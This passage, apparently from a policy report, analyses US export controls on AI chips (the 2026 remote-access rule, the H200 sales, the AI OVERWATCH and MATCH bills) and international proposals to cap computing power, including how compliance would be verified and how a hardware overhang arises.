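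If a foreign data center can't or won't give its supplier enough information about how it checks its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Previously, a supplier might have treated the missing information as a lack of evidence and gone ahead with the sale.

An exception covers recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a narrow definition that requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video app could rent a large cluster to choose which clips to show, but would lose the exception if it also used the cluster to generate clips.

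BIS gave data centers that were already supplying "significant" computing power to these customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that applying by that date is not enough. The rule doesn't expressly define "significant" for this purpose, although the 12 million limit is the obvious candidate.

A separate provision requires a licence for nearly all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. When reviewing an application, BIS considers national security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence, but their suppliers must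 send BIS a monthly report giving the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and the destination.

In July 2026, the Commerce Department announced an easing of controls for the UAE, BIS reports. Chips going there need a licence unless every company in the transaction is on a preapproved list, according to Holland & Knight.

### A Malaysian example

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a company in Kuala Lumpur whose parent is Chinese. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the customer has access to 7.9 million aggregate TPP, about two-thirds of the limit. If the center has no other customers from embargoed countries, it does not need a licence under section 744.24.

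The customer then asks for 1,000 chips.

| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| 757 | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 15,832,000 | Yes |

BIS treats the change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, although the chips are already in the building and there is no new export. The operator must get a licence before it gives the customer a 758th chip, even if it bought the chips from another Malaysian company and had no part in importing them.

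If the operator has to buy 500 more chips to fill the order, the supplier also needs a licence. Sending the chips to Malaysia is enough to require one, and the supplier has a second reason if it knows about the Chinese-owned customer. Only the second reason could apply if the data center were American-owned.

The size of the data center can matter even below the limit. BIS says its 2023 rule already covers chips sent to a data center where a company from an embargoed country is the primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. The Kuala Lumpur company has 500 of the 2,000 chips, or 25%. If the data center had only 800 chips, the same rental would be 62.5%, and on BIS's reading a supplier that knew of the arrangement would have needed a licence.

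The limit is harder to apply when two unrelated Chinese-owned customers have access to 500 chips each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think it is unclear whether the operator must add them together. WilmerHale describe the limit as covering all such companies' combined access at a data center, which would put the total at 1,000, so a cautious operator would add them.

Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers. A B300 has a TPP of more than 50,000, so fewer than 240 of them (30 eight-chip servers) reach 12 million.

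### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

Export control law traditionally applies to goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents an H100 receives only the results of its calculations. For this reason, as WilmerHale points out, BIS used to advise companies that providers of computing capacity were not subject to the regulations.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It had not become law when BIS released the rule. WilmerHale sees BIS's support as a sign that the agency believed it needed a new statute.

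BIS's best reply is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 itself counts a change of end use as an in-country transfer. A data center that stops serving Malaysian banks and starts training a model for a Chinese company has arguably changed the end use of its chips, even though they haven't moved. BIS can then say that it is regulating the hardware, and that the service matters only as evidence of how the operator uses the chips. The bill's failure doesn't prove much either way, since Congress can consider a clearer law without thinking the existing one is useless.

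This argument supports some parts of the rule better than others. BIS has long required licences for shipments to prohibited end uses, so the duty on a supplier who knows what a data center will do with new chips seems fairly secure. The duty on an operator who changes customers has less precedent, though the statutory definition helps support it. The 90-day deadline looks weakest, because an operator that continues an old contract has not clearly exported, reexported or transferred anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

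BIS also says in the preamble that the 2023 restriction "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to Chinese companies, and advises anyone who broke it to submit a voluntary disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. A company that followed BIS's published advice on cloud services could reasonably complain if BIS now punished it, especially because the text of the 2023 restriction did not include the 50% test.

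The courts may not settle these questions soon. The 2018 Act makes it difficult to sue BIS directly, because it exempts the agency's work under the Act from the usual procedure for challenging agency rules.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The argument for the rule is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them across the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, with the same risks as a shipment to China. The growth of chip imports in Southeast Asia supports this concern, although import figures cannot show how much of the computing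 power went to Chinese customers.

For the United States, renting out chips has one advantage over selling them, which is that an operator can end a customer's access in minutes, while nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen. Chinese developers who can no longer rent will also have more reason to buy from Huawei or from smugglers. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve rentals that it can supervise. It is not known whether it will, and refusing nearly all applications would give up the ability to cut off access.

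Chipmakers had already objected to worldwide licensing in April 2025, in response to the Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, complained that the government had imposed quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. SIA (2025) called the approach "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise". Much of this criticism does not apply to section 744.24, which has no country quotas and depends on both the size of the cluster and the customer. The criticism applies more strongly to the licences for the five countries. A Brazilian university that wants a few H100s for medical research has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, just as a large cloud company would.

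The immediate problem for data center operators is that their existing contracts may not let them find out who their customers' customers are or how they use the computing power, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn. Operators may have to renegotiate those contracts, measure each customer's use in TPP and obtain a licence within 90 days. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but the comment period does not postpone the deadline. BIS could reply that an operator renting out hundreds of chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, can reasonably ask who is using them. That is fair for new contracts but less convincing for existing ones. BIS could meet the objection by letting operators continue while their applications are pending.

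The limit is low. WilmerHale observe that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed small orders with more than twice as much computing power without a licence. Running 757 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days gives about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a developer would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. The limit will therefore catch many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model.

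There is still a case for setting the limit low. A developer that wanted to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days while staying under the limit would have to rent from about 43 unconnected providers and find a way to train one model across all of them. With a limit ten times higher, it would need only five. A low limit also covers clusters that run finished models for users, which need far fewer chips than training clusters do. However, BIS would have to review more applications, many of them for ordinary business.

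Governments in the five countries could instead object that the rule gives American companies an advantage in a market that several of these governments have been trying to build for their own firms. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without the new destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. BIS also says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, so a government could face penalties for the conduct of a private data center.

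The United States responds that these governments can improve their position, because BIS considers a country's own controls when it reviews applications. Malaysia has begun to collect information that would help. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). From those records, BIS could tell where the chips are and whether they are running, but the operator would still have to find out who is using them.

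## Delaying a rival's access to advanced chips

An export control can be useful even if it only delays a rival's access to chips. If a new chip reaches Chinese developers two years after it reaches American ones, the Americans have two years of training and running models on better hardware. A policy of delay controls the timing of access, unlike the licensing rules in the previous section, which mostly determine who may have chips.

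A government can let a rival buy only older generations of chips, ban sales of a generation for a fixed period, give domestic buyers first claim on the supply, or restrict the machines the rival needs to make its own. Since 2022, American politicians have tried or proposed all of these against China.

### Selling only older generations

A government can quickly give up a delay, as the US did with Nvidia's H20 chip. In July 2025, three months after BIS began requiring licences for the chip, officials told Nvidia they would grant them. The Trump administration had insisted during that spring's trade talks that the H20 was not up for discussion. Yet *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The American negotiators had wanted China to export more rare-earth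 minerals. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which Nvidia had introduced two years earlier. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* cites an estimate that the H200 has roughly twice the H20's performance, but the gain is much larger for training a model than for generating text for a single user.

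The US government's share rose to 25%, which it now collects as a tariff. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, the government collects the duty there, and the chips then go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour. The payment does not slow China down, and it gives the government a financial interest in more sales. So far that interest is small. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and 25% of that is $600 million.

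Companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, which draws on records released by a House committee. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were to receive 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

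Beijing caused much of the delay. Even before the first licences, Chinese regulators had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware. They later withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping that month and did not say why. By then China had largely refused deliveries, according to CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

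These numbers are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China, or the count may be too high. Either way, only a small fraction of what BIS approved seems to have reached Chinese data centers.

### Fixed-term bans and first claims

Nvidia also asked to sell chips from its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, to China, and the Trump administration refused. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write that refusal into law for a set period.

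The length of the proposed ban has changed from draft to draft. When a House committee approved the bill in January 2026, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years, Roll Call reported. The Senate text of April had no end date. In July the Senate included a version with an 18-month term in its annual defence bill, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office. Lau and colleagues describe a version circulating in November that would have made the ban permanent, but in a later account, dated 4 December, Eastland reports that the text cleared by congressional leaders set a term of at least 18 months. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the administration could still lobby for changes.

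If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would run to the middle of 2028. By then, Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began selling in volume around the end of 2024, would be about three and a half years old. Nvidia is already selling the next generation, Vera Rubin. When the ban ended, decisions would return to BIS, which could keep refusing licences.

The April text would also have cancelled existing licences for weaker chips such as the H200 and required BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the government had sent Congress a national AI strategy. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the House bill in January because he thought it would weaken the president's position with China. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee, said Congress "is not a good regulator" and worried that its reviews might delay production.

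The GAIN AI Act, which Banks championed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support. Banks later accused the company of spending $5 million on that lobbying.

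American buyers' first claim on chips delays a rival only while chips are scarce. If American orders exceed supply, Chinese buyers wait until those orders are filled, and if Nvidia has chips to spare, they hardly wait at all. The length of the delay depends on the market, not on a judgement about security. Banks's office says the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the act's core principles. But the rule's conditions, a 50% cap and proof that American supply won't suffer, are looser than a first claim, because Nvidia can fill a Chinese order that meets them while an American company is still waiting.

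### Restricting the machines that make chips

Keeping finished chips from China achieves less if Chinese factories can make similar ones. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the country's advanced factories use its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water to sharpen the pattern, but they can't print the finest patterns in a single pass. Factories can instead divide a dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them in turn, a method called multi-patterning. This takes more machine time, and each extra pass adds a risk of misalignment, which leads to more faulty chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced processors.

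American rules are stricter than allied ones, especially on maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, while the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. The Netherlands already requires export licences for some immersion lithography machines.

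Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close this gap. It would ban sales of immersion machines to all of China. An earlier draft also banned cryogenic etch tools, which carve circuits into very cold wafers, but Tom's Hardware's *congress moves to strip commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed them. The bill would also cover every factory run by five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that current controls focus on individual factories, so a company can buy a machine for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one.

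Under the bill, allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 more days under certain conditions. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls through the foreign direct product rule, which covers the Dutch and Japanese machines because they depend on American technology.

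The version that leaders cleared in December restricts servicing less. In late November the bill still required licences for repairs, software updates and technical support at the listed factories, and set a policy of refusing those licences. Eastland reports that companies would now need American permission but would not face an outright ban. How much this changes in practice depends on BIS, which could refuse nearly every application or approve routine maintenance.

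Cutting off servicing may hold back Chinese chipmakers more than banning new sales of chipmaking machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban might not reduce their output until about 2029. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect the machines to stop working altogether within a year, but doubts they would fail that fast. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are mostly local Chinese hires, so the factories could employ them directly at higher pay.

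Parts would be harder to replace than people. A lithography machine regularly needs a new laser, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might offer a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other parts. Chinese firms also make etching and deposition tools (deposition adds thin layers of material to a wafer) that are nearly good enough for advanced production. They have no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines, and according to ChinaTalk, losing those might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

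The Dutch government opposes the bill because it wants to decide its own export controls. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that the aim was to stop the bill from passing. ChinaTalk points to 1982, when President Reagan ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan dropped the sanctions within months. The Dutch have less at stake than those governments did, since the equipment controls threaten one company's sales rather than a country's energy supply, and they have had several years of talks rather than a surprise order. But the United States has the same means of pressure, which only works if Washington is prepared to punish ASML, on which the American chip supply depends.

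### Whether a shortage of chips limits Chinese AI

The argument for delay assumes that Chinese developers are short of chips, that China cannot make enough of its own before the delay ends, and that the United States uses the time well.

The buyers' behaviour supports the first assumption. They sought 3.4 million American chips in six months. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that when BIS released its remote access rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". Lau has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, but a company with plenty of chips at home would not much mind losing rented ones.

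Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found that about 15% of their total computing power was in China and about 75% was in the United States. The survey covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so the Chinese share could well be wrong. That share also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the survey counted chips by location.

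Chinese models have lagged by less than one might expect from this difference in hardware. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It measured how long it took a Chinese model to match an American model's score on an index of many tests. This assumes that the tests measure the same ability in both, but developers sometimes tune models to do well on well-known tests. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models that companies use internally.

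If progress depended only on training compute, which doubles every six months, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would be roughly 14 months behind (log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings). But much besides hardware must matter. Chinese developers may have made up some of the difference by learning from published research, training on the outputs of American models, or concentrating their chips on fewer projects.

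The seven-month lag is weak evidence about the controls' effect because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. Chinese developers were already behind before October 2022, and American developers have also had more money to spend. The controls also haven't limited Chinese developers to domestic chips. They bought A800s, H800s and H20s legally and rented computing power abroad, and some may have used banned chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell hardware. If the study is right, the lag reflects a ban that developers could get around, and a tighter one might have produced a longer lag.

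### Whether China can replace the chips in time

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former member of Congress who opposes the bills. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with what Kessler told Congress in June 2025, that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Shipments can include chips from stock, and the two counts may define a chip differently, but the gap is large enough that neither deserves much confidence. SMIC, which makes Huawei's advanced processors, doesn't publish how many it produces. Its share of world foundry revenue is little help in estimating that number, because most of its revenue comes from ordinary chips.

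The table compares Huawei's shipments with the H200 sales by TPP, counting every Huawei chip as an Ascend 910C and every American one as an H200. It is based on the assumption that China held 15% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or 2.4 million.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with China's assumed stock |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that $2.4 billion would buy at $30,000 each | 80,000 | 3% |
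| Huawei's shipments, first half of 2026 | 460,000 | 19% |
| American chips BIS approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 37% |
| American chips that companies asked to ship | 3,400,000 | 142% |

The Huawei figure is probably too high, because some of those chips were likely weaker models and because Nvidia's software and links let its customers run their chips closer to peak speed. The American figures are a little low, since the MI325X has about 30% more TPP than the H200.

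Even with this generous count, the American chips BIS approved would have matched nearly a year of Huawei's shipments. Selling older generations could therefore have shortened China's delay considerably if Beijing had let the chips in, but the sales that did go through made little difference.

Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by 110% over roughly the same period, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. Shipments are measured in units and revenue in dollars, but each new Nvidia generation does more work per dollar, so Huawei does not appear to be catching up in total computing power. It could still supply enough chips for particular uses that worry American officials, such as military work, which may need only a small part of China's stock.

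Stockpiling before controls begin weakens their early effect. Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 and had not passed it by early December. With the 150 days for talks and a possible 90-day extension, American controls might not begin until the second half of 2027, giving Chinese factories more than a year's warning. However, ASML's forecast shows no sign of a last-minute rush. It expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, perhaps because Chinese companies had already bought so much.

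### Whether anyone uses the lead

The value of a lead depends on what the United States does with it. The country might use the time to strengthen its defences, test models more carefully, or negotiate with China from a better position. It might also just build faster, in which case the delay changes who is ahead but not how safely either side proceeds.

The Senate's April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act directs the Commerce Secretary to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must estimate how many chips China can make, analyse what China could do with domestic chips alone, and assess whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American ones. Much of this is evidence one would want before passing the Act's ban, but the Act leaves it to this later plan.

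Bessent's use of the H20 restriction shows that a government can also trade its lead for something else. That is reasonable if the minerals are worth more than the delay, but companies and allies would struggle to plan around a restriction that officials may trade away at the next summit. A law would be harder to trade away. ChinaTalk argues that it could even help American negotiators, who could tell their Chinese counterparts that they had no power to lift the restriction. In 1974, Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms while the White House was seeking better relations, so Moscow had less reason to blame the White House. China might not distinguish between Congress and the White House now, particularly if the president signs the bill.

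### The case against delay

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the chip controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become his company's main Chinese rival. A Townhall contributor who voted in Congress for a 1998 law on satellite exports thinks Congress is about to repeat that mistake. The law put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicts something similar for chipmaking machines.

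The comparison is only partly convincing, because European companies could already build satellites, whereas no Chinese company can yet make a machine like ASML's best. It fits AI chips better, since Huawei has a product to sell and a protected market to sell it in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, replies that selling to China would not save American companies either. She says, as quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), that China uses imported technology, copies it and then drives the original makers out of business.

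American officials allowed H200 sales to China partly on the argument that access to American chips would slow its push for independence. Beijing turned most of the chips away so that Chinese companies would buy domestic ones, which suggests that China would pursue its own industry whether or not the United States sold to it. However, the offer came after three years of controls and one reversal over the H20, which gave China good reason not to depend on American supply again. The earlier controls may have caused the refusal that now makes further sales pointless, and relaxing them did not undo it.

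The loss of revenue is easier to measure. Sales of licensed chips to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, while its total revenue roughly doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote access rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, The Vanguard USA reports. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. Jefferies could be right about the lost Chinese orders and Kress about the total, but only while demand exceeds supply. If the shortage ends, Nvidia's revenue will suffer from the loss of the Chinese market, which Huawei has had several years to take.

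ASML would lose more, and sooner. Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut its revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. The licence requirement in the December text could cost ASML anywhere from very little to nearly that much. Congress would be asking a Dutch company to bear a larger proportional loss than Nvidia has so far, to support a lead held mainly by American AI developers.

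## Slowing the growth of computing power for everyone

The export controls in the previous section slow China down but leave American developers free to build as fast as they can. In the 2020 interview, Arden Koehler worried that faster hardware, whoever owned it, would leave less time for safety research. Some researchers now want governments to slow AI development everywhere, including at home, so that AI capabilities don't grow faster than people's ability to control them.

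The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent this. *The Closing Window*, by their colleague Peter Barnett, examines how governments could lose the ability to carry out such a plan. It is also relevant to people worried about lesser harms, because slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same inspections as halting it.

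### How a cap would work

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips. It would update the register every 90 days. Owners of big data centers could keep them in place and let inspectors in, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, which would run the treaty together at first, could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

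The treaty sets these limits on clusters and training runs:

| What the limit covers | Level | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters outside monitored data centers | 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) | – |
| Training without approval | 10²² operations | 7 days |
| Further training of a model that already exists | 10²³ operations | 10 weeks |
| Training of a new model | 10²⁴ operations | 2 years |

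The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. The cap on new models is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation to train as the cap allows, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because the treaty restricts training but not inference. Many are public, so the treaty sets a lower cap on further training to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

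A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an agreed list.

The cluster limit is so strict that a single server with eight B300s exceeds it. BIS's limit for remote access is about 47 times as high. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because few individuals own that many and a cluster that small would take two years to reach the cap. They concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, which makes the limit the hardest part of the plan to enforce.

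China would also need to know that a registered American data center was not secretly training a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to verify this. The operator records what each chip did, inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check the records, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

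Inspectors could also restrict the links between chips, which training depends on much more than inference does. If each group of, say, 128 chips had fast links inside it and only slow links to the outside, the chips could still answer users, but the groups could not train a model together efficiently. Training methods that need less communication make this restriction less secure. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed still needed years of development, though they think inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without them. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off.

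### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new ways of building AI, including models that improve by computing for longer when they answer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can run and spread without people |
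| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Tampering with the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

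Most of the developments in the first group involve knowledge or software, which nobody can recall once it has spread. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it, because training leaves copies on many machines. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, including very small ones.

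Three of the four reversible developments are political. Governments can change their minds about inspections, but that would help little if they did so only after someone had released a dangerous model. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. For the same reason, a government can't easily tell whether it is acting ten years too soon, so his case is more convincing for precautions with few downsides than for an immediate halt.

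He recommends that governments count chips now, keep chip production concentrated, and encourage small buyers to rent from large cloud companies instead of owning chips. American policy towards China makes it harder to keep production concentrated. If export controls push China to expand its own production, inspectors will need access to SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's, and only the Chinese government can grant access to SMIC's.

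### How better algorithms erode a cap

If governments froze the world's computing power but left research alone, two years of better algorithms would help developers as much as having 9 times as many chips at the lowest rate given earlier (threefold a year), or 3,600 times as many at the highest (sixtyfold a year).

A freeze would still slow progress. Training compute has been doubling about every six months, so without the freeze it would have grown another 16-fold in two years, for a total gain of 144-fold at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. Measured in doublings, the freeze removes more than half of the growth at the slower rate but only a quarter at the faster one. It might remove somewhat more in practice, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

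Inspectors would also have to keep lowering the cluster limit. To offset two years of threefold improvement a year, they would need to cut it from 16 H100s to fewer than two. At the sixtyfold rate, the limit would fall to 1/225 of an H100, about a seventy-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Governments would then be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

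For this reason, the draft treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues admit restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could track them. The failed American attempt to restrict the RSA algorithm suggests restricting research would be difficult, and it would be harder if AI systems could do the research themselves. Progress can also come in large steps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate.

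The published rates differ largely because researchers measure different things. Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared how much compute language models needed to predict text equally well. This captures improvements in a model's initial training. Estimates based on ability tests tend to be higher, because test scores also rise when developers use better data, train the model further, or teach it with a larger model's answers. The compute that went into the larger model usually doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. Comparing only the most efficient new models also gives a faster rate than comparing typical ones.

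Much of the faster rate may therefore come from small models catching up with large ones. A small model can learn from an existing large one, but this alone does not produce abilities that no model has yet. If a cap stopped developers from training larger models, others might still match today's best models cheaply at the faster rate, while progress beyond them would be slower. A regulator who thinks today's models are already dangerous should plan for the faster rate.

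### The hardware overhang

A pause on training may only postpone the danger if companies keep buying chips during it. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new chips at once, together with any better algorithms they have found. This stock of unused computing power is called a hardware overhang. The table shows how much more effective computing power could go into the first large model after a two-year pause than went into the last one before it, if past trends in training compute and algorithms continued.

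| What stops for two years | Jump if algorithms improve 3× a year | Jump if algorithms improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 144-fold | 57,600-fold |
| Large training runs and growth in computing power | 9-fold | 3,600-fold |
| Large training runs, growth in computing power and research on algorithms | None | None |

If a pause does not also limit chips, AI ends up about as capable as it would have been without the pause, but developers get there in one step, with no chance to test the models in between and correct their faults. Limiting chips as well makes the jump one-sixteenth as large.

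Defenders of a training pause can reply that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, but that depends on how much of the demand comes from running models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could begin with a temporary pause, enforced, for example, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models. Companies would still earn money from their chips during such a pause, so they would have good reason to buy more.

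A better reply is that governments could lift a pause in stages. They could raise the training cap tenfold, let developers test the resulting models, and then raise it again. This would avoid a jump if the pause ended as planned, but not if a country abandoned the agreement. With 100,000 H100s running at the speed per chip assumed in the treaty's estimates, that country could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days.

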